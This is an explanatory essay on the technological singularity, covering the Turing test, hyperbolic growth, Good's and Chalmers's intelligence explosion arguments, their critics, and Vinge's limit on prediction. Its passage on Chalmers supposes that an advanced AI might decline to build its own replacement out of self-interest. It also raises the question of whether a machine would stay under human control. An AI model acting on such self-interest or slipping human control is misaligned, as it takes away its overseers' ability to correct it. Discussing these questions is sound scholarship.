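# The technological singularity, the Turing test, and what the public understands about them

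## What "singularity" and "Turing test" mean

In popular use, the technological singularity is the moment when artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence. The futurists who popularized the term usually meant a larger turning point, at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, outruns human ability to follow or predict it. They disagree about the details, sometimes seriously, but most of them see a machine that outthinks people as the cause of the singularity rather than the singularity itself.

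Short definitions of the singularity are easy to find. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*, from July 2026, explains the "singularity point" as the moment when AI gets better than humans at generating results. Reference works sometimes also mention the Turing test. EBSCO's *Technological singularity* credits the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil with the definition "machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence", and the next sentence gives his forecast that AI would pass the Turing test in 2029. A reader could easily conclude that a machine that passes the test has brought about the singularity, or at least shown that it has arrived.

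The popular definition often combines the claim that a machine can think better than people do with the claim that it can pass for a person in conversation. A machine could do either without the other.

### Passing for human

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, calling it the "imitation game". Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* describes a version in which an interviewer exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The more often interviewers mistake the machine for the human, the better it does.

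*AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two large language models had passed. The significance of this result depends on what one thinks the test measures. Kurzweil has set a high standard for passing, and AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon* quotes a forecast that treats passing a "valid" Turing test as the same event as "achieving human levels of intelligence." Even on that generous reading, the best a machine can do is pass for a person, so no score on the test would show that it is more intelligent than one.

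### Surpassing human intelligence

This half of the popular definition is less clear than it sounds, because it leaves out which human abilities machines must surpass. As AI Myths points out, a basic calculator already far exceeds humans at arithmetic. Nobody thinks the singularity began with the pocket calculator, so the claim has to be about intellectual ability in general, and at least two thresholds of that ability need names.

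Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. The boundary isn't sharp. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that researchers commonly expect AGI to require about human performance on most of the capabilities that benchmarks test. Some disagree. The AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system could score well on every benchmark and still fall short.

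Superintelligence is a much higher bar. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition of it as an intellect much better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The statistician I. J. Good described much the same idea in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine". Bostrom's definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. "AI surpasses human intelligence" could refer to a machine slightly better than an average office worker or to one far better than every living scientist, and the popular definition doesn't specify which.

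The popular definition leaves out a third term, recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Good expected this to result in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Scholars who argue about the singularity tend to treat this process as central. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving artificial agents will "quickly" become many times more intelligent than an ordinary person. If AI slightly surpassed human ability and then stopped improving, it would meet the popular definition but not Thorstad's, which requires both self-improvement and speed.

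Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Minor examples already exist, such as AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the basic operation of neural networks) and AI that helps write the code for its successors. Under this definition, someone can consistently believe that recursive self-improvement has started and that no explosion will follow.

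### What a singularity is in mathematics

The word "singularity" came from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is not well-behaved, typically because it has no finite value there. A quantity that grows over time toward such a point exceeds every finite level by a particular date.

Ordinary exponential growth never does this, however fast it is. Take two quantities that both start at 1 and initially grow by 5% a year. The exponential one keeps growing at 5% a year, so dx/dt = 0.05x and its value after t years is e^(0.05t). The hyperbolic one's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so it grows at 10% a year when it reaches 2 and 100% a year when it reaches 20. Its equation is dx/dt = 0.05x², which has the solution x = 1/(1 − 0.05t).

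| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.7 | no finite value |

The two quantities are almost the same for the first few years, but their doubling times differ. The exponential quantity doubles about every 14 years, forever. The hyperbolic quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on. This infinite series of shrinking intervals adds up to exactly 20 years, at which point the formula divides by zero.

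Ord explains that any equation of the form dx/dt = kxʳ has a singularity at a finite date if r is greater than 1, so the exponent need not be 2. With r = 1.1 in the example above, the singularity would occur in year 200.

At least one famous forecast is of this literal kind, and its date has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. That assumption gives almost exactly the hyperbolic equation above. Their best fit for the population N in year t was N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, which matched the historical figures to within about 7% and made the population infinite in late 2026.

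The paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains to Gibbs (2026) that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve was meant seriously, and it tracked world population fairly well for three decades after publication, until about 1993, but then failed badly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives about 17 billion people for 2016, when the real population was still below 8 billion. Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility the model left out.

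As this episode shows, a hyperbola can fit very well for a long time, and even have a sensible mechanism behind it, but something missing from the equation tends to take over before the date when the curve would reach infinity. Ord notes that physicists often read singularities as signs of where a model must break down.

### Why most "singularities" are not singularities

The computer scientist Ed Felten questioned whether machine intelligence would become literally infinite in a January 2018 series of blog posts that begins with Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A literal singularity, he argued, would require machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect such growth and thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. He added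 that even faster-than-exponential growth need not produce a singularity.

In a second post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten argues that exponential growth, the obvious fallback if the literal version is ruled out, doesn't amount to an explosion. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially without making its owner suddenly rich. Computing power doubled about every 18 months for decades, a ten-billion-fold improvement that Felten considered a big deal but not a fundamental change to human existence. He also points out that over more than 30 years, chess programs' hardware and algorithms improved exponentially, while their Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) rose linearly. If designing better machines is like chess, ever greater intelligence would produce only modest gains in the next machine.

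The claim that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially looks wrong. In a comment under the first post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than that over the long run. He gave the example of population, which once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then at 0.1%, then at 1%. Von Foerster's curve describes the same pattern.

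The chess example is also weaker than it looks. Elo ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether chess programs improved "linearly" or "exponentially" therefore depends on the choice of scale, and intelligence has no agreed scale.

Felten's remaining point, that growth can outrun every exponential without being singular, is right, and Ord has since worked it out in detail. For example, a quantity that squares itself every ten years goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero and it eventually overtakes any exponential, but it has a finite value on every date. Kurzweil, the person most associated with the word "singularity", thought the long-run data showed this kind of growth, which is called doubly exponential. Ord quotes him doubting that anyone could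 get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

So Felten's conclusion still holds without one of its premises. Most forecasts called "singularity" don't contain a mathematical singularity. Even where researchers write equations in which a quantity becomes infinite, Ord is not sure that any of them expects the real quantity to do so; they expect the model to fail first.

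That matters less than the title of Felten's post might suggest, because a forecast can be wrong that a quantity will become infinite and still be right about everything people care about. In the table above, the hyperbolic quantity has grown 200-fold by five weeks before year 20. If the curve flattened there, the preceding decade would still have been extraordinary. Christiano similarly argues that if economic growth rose to 10% or 100% a year, it would be finite, but most people would call it a singularity anyway.

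### A borrowed word

Futurists borrowed the word "singularity" as an analogy from more than one source. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces it to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, with the rate of progress as the function. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history in the 1950s. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who applied the word to machine intelligence in 1983, compared the transition to the centre of a black hole.

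The mathematical comparison is about speed, with a curve that turns vertical, while Vinge's black hole is about a point past which an observer can't see the future. Someone can accept either comparison and reject the other, and much of the disagreement among futurists starts with this difference.

Physics also shows that an infinity can come from the way something is described or measured. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity was an artefact of the coordinates, while the one at the centre was not. Ord suggests that measures of AI could mislead in the same way. If a system becomes perfectly reliable at its tasks, the average time it works before making a mistake goes to infinity, but its percentage of right answers only rises from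 nearly 100% to 100%.

### Three ways to misunderstand it

With a word this overloaded, complaints about confusion are no surprise. The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, finds "considerable confusion" around the concept and blames much of it on writers who use the same phrase for different things. But "the public misunderstands the singularity" could mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence:

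- People have not heard of the idea. A survey can test this directly, by asking whether respondents recognise the term.
- People have heard of it and give it the wrong meaning. Testing this takes respondents' own definitions and also a correct one to hold them against, which is awkward when the specialists disagree. Some errors are still fairly clear. Wood's example is the notion that the singularity is when an AI "becomes self-aware", which confuses a change in capability with the arrival of consciousness.
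- People hold false beliefs about what AI can do and when. Someone who thinks that no machine has ever passed a Turing test is mistaken about machines, whatever they take the word "singularity" to mean. Researchers can check beliefs about present systems against the record. For beliefs about dates they have only other people's forecasts to compare with.

A person can be unfamiliar with the term, define it wrongly, or be mistaken about AI without having the other two problems. Somebody who has never heard the term may have an accurate idea of what a chatbot can do, and knowledge of the machines may be years out of date even in a person who can recite Good's definition. A poll that finds low awareness of the term is therefore no evidence that people define it badly, and a bad definition in a newspaper doesn't show that its readers are wrong about AI.

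## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long. People still debate it sixty years later, largely because it leaves out how much better each machine will be than the one before and how long each will take to build.

### Good's argument and its proviso

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

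1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design something better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats until human intelligence is far behind.

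Good left the fourth step implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled it out in *The Singularity*. Without this step, the argument would show only that machines could outdo human engineers, which is not enough to establish an intelligence explosion.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The full sentence, which Gizmodo prints, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often drop this condition. Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* leaves it out too. Without it, the sentence implies that people could stop inventing whether or not the machine cooperated. Good's paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

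Good also thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was far too soon. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
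2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

AI++ is superintelligence. Chalmers allows centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each later step, so his argument doesn't depend on anything happening suddenly. The central event in the popular definition, AI surpassing human intelligence, is only AI+, the middle step.

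Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. People might prevent the research, and an AI+ might be intelligent enough to realize that building its own replacement isn't in its interests.

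In 2010 the first premise, that human-level AI will be built, was bold. Chalmers thought it somewhat more likely than not that this would happen before 2100, and would have been surprised to see it by 2040. Sceptics now put more of their effort into disputing the other two premises.

The second premise, from AI to AI+, depends on an extendible method, which is a way of producing intelligence that its users can easily improve to get more intelligence. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence very reliably, but it isn't extendible because, as Chalmers notes, better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Emulating a brain on a computer may not be extendible either, because making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is different, because if a learning algorithm and data produce a machine as intelligent as a person, then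 a better algorithm or a longer training run will probably produce a more intelligent one. Anyone who denies this has to think that human intelligence happens to be at or near a ceiling, either for minds in general or for the minds people can build, which would be quite a coincidence.

The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers describes this as the "most crucial assumption" in the argument, and simple arithmetic shows why.

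If the first new machine is 10% more capable than its designers, and every later generation improves by another 10%, capability rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never gets more than about 21% above where it started. Every machine in this second sequence still designs a better one, so Good's reasoning is correct about each step, but no explosion follows.

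Some critics object that there is no single thing called intelligence that could explode. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need one. It needs some ability that helps to create more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about, such as skill in science. This second requirement limits the argument, because machines could become extremely good at writing software without becoming wise. Anyone who expects them to become wise as well needs a separate argument for it.

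### How long each generation takes

Even steady 10% gains don't settle how fast any of this would happen. Forty-nine generations could take a year or a millennium.

Chalmers therefore distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers let machine designers produce still faster computers in less time. Either could occur without the other. The table shows two possible patterns for how long each generation takes to design, both starting at 24 months.

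| Design cycle | Length if each is half the last | Total time | Length if each is a fifth longer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 2 years | 24 months | 2 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 3 years | 29 months | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 3.9 years | 50 months | 14.9 years |
| 10 | 1.4 days | just under 4 years | 124 months | 51.9 years |

If the first cycle takes 24 months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 48 months, because the cycle times add up to a finite total, as the doubling times of the hyperbolic quantity do. If each cycle instead takes a fifth longer than the one before, ten generations take about 52 years, and the tenth alone takes more than ten years. Most of the dispute over the intelligence explosion is about which pattern AI research would follow.

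If each cycle takes a fixed fraction f of the time the last one took, then infinitely many cycles fit into 24/(1 − f) months for any f below 1, not just one half. But when f is 0.99, the total is 200 years, so shrinking cycles alone don't guarantee anything sudden.

Chalmers accepts that physics would cut the series short, and argues only that the physical limits are probably far above the level of human thought. Ord adds that the time each generation takes matters more than people tend to notice. If every cycle of the feedback loop takes at least some fixed time, capability stays finite on every date, however large the gain from each cycle.

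### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that Kurzweil's singularity would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the steps of their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software must come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively for us to understand the brain by 2045.

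Allen and Greaves expected the opposite. *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes their description of a "complexity brake": the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that engineers can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Chalmers had already pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding. But Good, like Allen, thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both.

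The critics of the brake have turned out to be right on this point, though not because anyone simulated a brain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Developers built those systems by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, without needing a detailed theory of the brain.

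The complexity brake was an objection to Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI. A broader version challenges his third. Perhaps every field, including AI research, works the way Allen and Greaves thought neuroscience did, with each advance harder than the one before.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Chalmers briefly defends the proportionality thesis by arguing that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing came up with a computer, while an average person would have come up with nothing of importance. Chalmers thought that a 10% gain in intelligence would, if anything, yield a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

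Thorstad rebuts this argument. The example is one data point from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of machines. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but no good at designing computers.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a more detailed argument, which Thorstad thinks also fails. In Bostrom's model, the speed at which AI improves equals the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. In one case he considers, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supports the assumption of falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, the long-running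 regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, which he supposes took roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists' estimates that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make the remaining problems easier. Even a mild decline in productivity would become severe when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

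All of this seems right, but it omits the rapid growth in the number of researchers during an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on whether that number grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

Moore's law is a good illustration, but it doesn't entirely support Thorstad's argument. Over 43 years, the necessary research rose eighteen-fold, while doubling every two years would have improved chips about three-million-fold. Chips weren't doing the research, so the extra effort had to come from people and money. If chips had been doing it, and the research workforce had grown in step with their capacity, that workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research.

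Chan and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, apply this reasoning to AI software. They assume that AI has taken over all AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays about the same. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

The key number is the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If it is 2, one doubling of the workforce produces two doublings of software quality, which produce two further doublings of the workforce, and progress speeds up. If it is below 1, each doubling of the workforce produces less than one doubling of software quality, and progress fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

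Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, from historical data on three subfields of AI. Averaging across the subfields, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. This is the shrinking pattern from the table, with f at 0.76 instead of 0.5. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

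These figures are very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% intervals extend well below 1, down to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are also compatible with a fizzle. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, and some gains that look like better software may be due to more computing power, which would make the true number lower. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make the number higher. The evidence leans towards acceleration, but I think no more than moderately.

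Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. The pattern that Felten saw in chess, with exponential inputs and linear gains, also appears in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. As with chess, this comparison depends heavily on the choice of scale. But the objection does show that the recent models have shifted away from intelligence itself. Ord notes that when a model tracks the efficiency of AI, it describes a "labour explosion", with ever more researchers of a given quality, and not strictly an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. They take this as a reason to expect more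 acceleration, since gains in ability could then be worth more than the model assumes, but it is equally a reason to doubt that adding researchers would be enough to reach AI++.

### Hardware, experiments and waiting

A research process can also stall because one part of it can't speed up. In Thorstad's simple example, nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, so the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

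If a bottleneck limited the speedup to ten times, a decade of AI progress would still take only a year. That limit would keep AI from quickly developing into minds that regard people as people regard mice, but it would allow the explosion that worries Chan and colleagues, in which years of advances take months. Thorstad and more recent writers disagree partly because they are arguing about different kinds of explosion.

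Hardware is the most obvious bottleneck. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad reasonably doubts that anyone could make mining and construction thousands of times more efficient overnight. But an intelligence explosion might not need new hardware for a while. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's systems, OpenAI's existing chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

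Those researchers would still need chips to run experiments, which may be the most serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone. If trials must grow along with the largest models to test ideas properly, the limited data available suggest that a software-only explosion can't happen. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. If small trials can predict what will work at full size, the problem mostly goes away. Researchers already make such predictions from very small trials, but nobody has established the limits of the method. AI companies hold much of the data that would help settle the question.

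Training data could run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research provides some of the same quick feedback. Biology provides much less, partly because cells take time to grow, so an intelligence explosion might advance software much faster than laboratory science.

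Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a cleverer designer doesn't automatically shorten that. If the halving cycles in the table could never drop below three months, Ord's point would apply, and infinitely many generations would no longer fit into 48 months. But the first ten generations would still take only 63 months, a little over five years, compared with 52 years in the lengthening pattern. A minimum cycle time therefore removes the mathematical singularity without making progress slow. Developers may also be able to improve one model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

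### What AI researchers think

In several surveys, AI researchers have judged how likely a version of the argument is to be "broadly correct". In this version, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from a 2016 survey:

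| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median answer both times was "about even". According to an earlier version of that paper (2024), only 299 of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey answered the explosion question.

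The question that drew the "about even" answer assumes that AI already does nearly all the research and asks only whether progress "could" then speed up, so the answer is not a 50% forecast of an explosion. When Grace and colleagues asked about timing, respondents were more cautious. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 60% chance thirty years after. That looks more like Chalmers's "within decades" than like an explosion lasting months. The answers predate the AI systems that now do much of the coding at the leading companies, so they may be a poor guide to what researchers think today.

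Newer evidence comes from smaller groups. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build its successor without tripling the growth rate of effective compute.

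For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

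The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of an explosion. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how fast the systems had improved, and that earlier objections had turned out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics answered that the companies depend on investors and have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Some company researchers acknowledged that people who already believe in the idea are more likely to join them.

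## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Seven years before Good published his argument, the word "singularity" appeared in print as a name for the end of familiar human life. That use had no explicit connection to intelligent machines. The novelist Vernor Vinge later made the connection and added the claim that people living before the singularity can't know what will come after it.

### One sentence about von Neumann

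The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend. In it, he recalls a conversation about ever faster changes in technology and ways of life. The changes seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue".

Ulam devotes only one paraphrased sentence to this and doesn't say which speaker used the word. He doesn't mention machine intelligence there, although he covers von Neumann's work on computers and automata elsewhere in the obituary. In a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste", so readers probably shouldn't rely much on the exact wording.

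Nobody knows whether the two mathematicians meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense, but that sense fits unpredictability better than it fits runaway growth. Near an essential singularity, a function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity, and comes arbitrarily close to every value.

Von Neumann's published worries from those years were more practical. His 1955 essay, reprinted in Fortune's *Can we survive technology* (2013), argues that the industrial revolution had stayed safe by expanding into ever more territory and larger political units, but that by mid-century it was running out of room.

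In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, Vinge said von Neumann's idea was "not quite the same thing" as his own. Both men expected a situation that nobody could foresee, but Vinge thought the creation of something smarter than human would cause it, while von Neumann, as Vinge read him, attributed it to technological progress in general.

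### Vinge's argument

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, and put the idea in print in *Omni* magazine the following January. The fullest statement is Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Technology will soon create greater-than-human intelligence.
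2. That intelligence will then drive progress, in place of people.
3. Progress will become much faster, and will include the creation of still more intelligent minds, as Good expected.
4. The models people use to understand the world will stop working.

Vinge supports the third step by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by trying it out in the world, which takes generations. Humans can imagine the result instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that simulated results even faster would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the other animals.

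The fourth step doesn't follow from speed alone. A film played at ten times normal speed is hard to follow, but someone who slows it down can understand it. Vinge must also assume that the new minds would think in ways people couldn't understand at any speed.

A limit on prediction doesn't require anything to become infinite, so Felten's objection to literal singularities doesn't apply to it. Vinge conceded in 1998 that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity", but he liked its suggestion of a simple, smooth model failing.

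### The trouble with writing superhuman characters

Vinge's main evidence for a prediction limit came from his own profession. Early in his career he proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent person, and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To show such a character thinking, an author has to come up with the thoughts. An author can imitate a fast mind by spending a month on an idea that the character has in a second, but can't imitate a more intelligent mind this way.

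By 1983 Vinge believed that the problem affected whole settings as well as characters. He thought that a realistic story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold technology back enough for the world to stay intelligible. Ten years later he described science fiction writers as facing an "opaque wall across the future". In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he had avoided the problem in his own space novels by inventing a law of nature that restricts progress in some regions of space.

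This is suggestive but weak evidence about forecasting. A novelist needs particulars, such as what a character says next, while a forecaster may only need to know whether the world will use more energy, or whether there will still be people in it. Someone who fails completely at the first task could still do reasonably well at the second.

### Routes that don't go through AI

The popular definition of the singularity covers only one of the four routes in Vinge's paper:

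- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for reaching superhuman intelligence through networks and interfaces. He thought this was probably easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended chess tournaments for human-computer teams. He also thought the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else.

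He had hoped this route would also be safer, but ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a "rather sinister elite". Humans have evolved as rivals over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

These routes also complicate the idea of a prediction limit, because the limit might not apply to everyone. If some people became superhumanly intelligent, they might understand the new world perfectly well, and only everyone else would be unable to predict it.

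### Why human-level intelligence isn't enough

Vinge called superhuman intelligence the "essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of technology that society would never properly absorb. Machines only as intelligent as people would add many minds of a familiar kind, and we could still roughly predict their behavior from what we know about people.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. The weak kind is a human-equivalent mind running faster. Even this would be formidable, because at a million times human speed it would have almost two years to think for every minute that passed outside. The strong kind thinks better, and Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog. Even if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed, a thousand years of dog life might not add up to one human insight.

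The limit on prediction depends on the strong kind of superhuman intelligence. A very fast human mind would be hard to keep up with, but its aims and mistakes would be recognisable. Vinge expected human-level machines to lead to superhuman ones "shortly thereafter", so he had little need to consider a long period in between. Chalmers later defended this step, from AI to AI+, at more length.

### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

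Vinge's 1993 paper opens with the prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based this largely on steady improvements in computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, there might never be a singularity.

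He later told Reason magazine that he stood by the dates, and added that the singularity might not happen at all. The thirty years ended in 2023, and the wider window has about four years left.

### What "unknowable" rules out

In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Vinge called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". Taken literally, this would undermine almost every confident claim about the singularity, including his own, because nobody could say whether the world afterwards would be wonderful or terrible. Yet in his 1993 paper he warns that it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility, and describes future minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to go on, but analogies would not help if the world after the singularity were completely unknowable.

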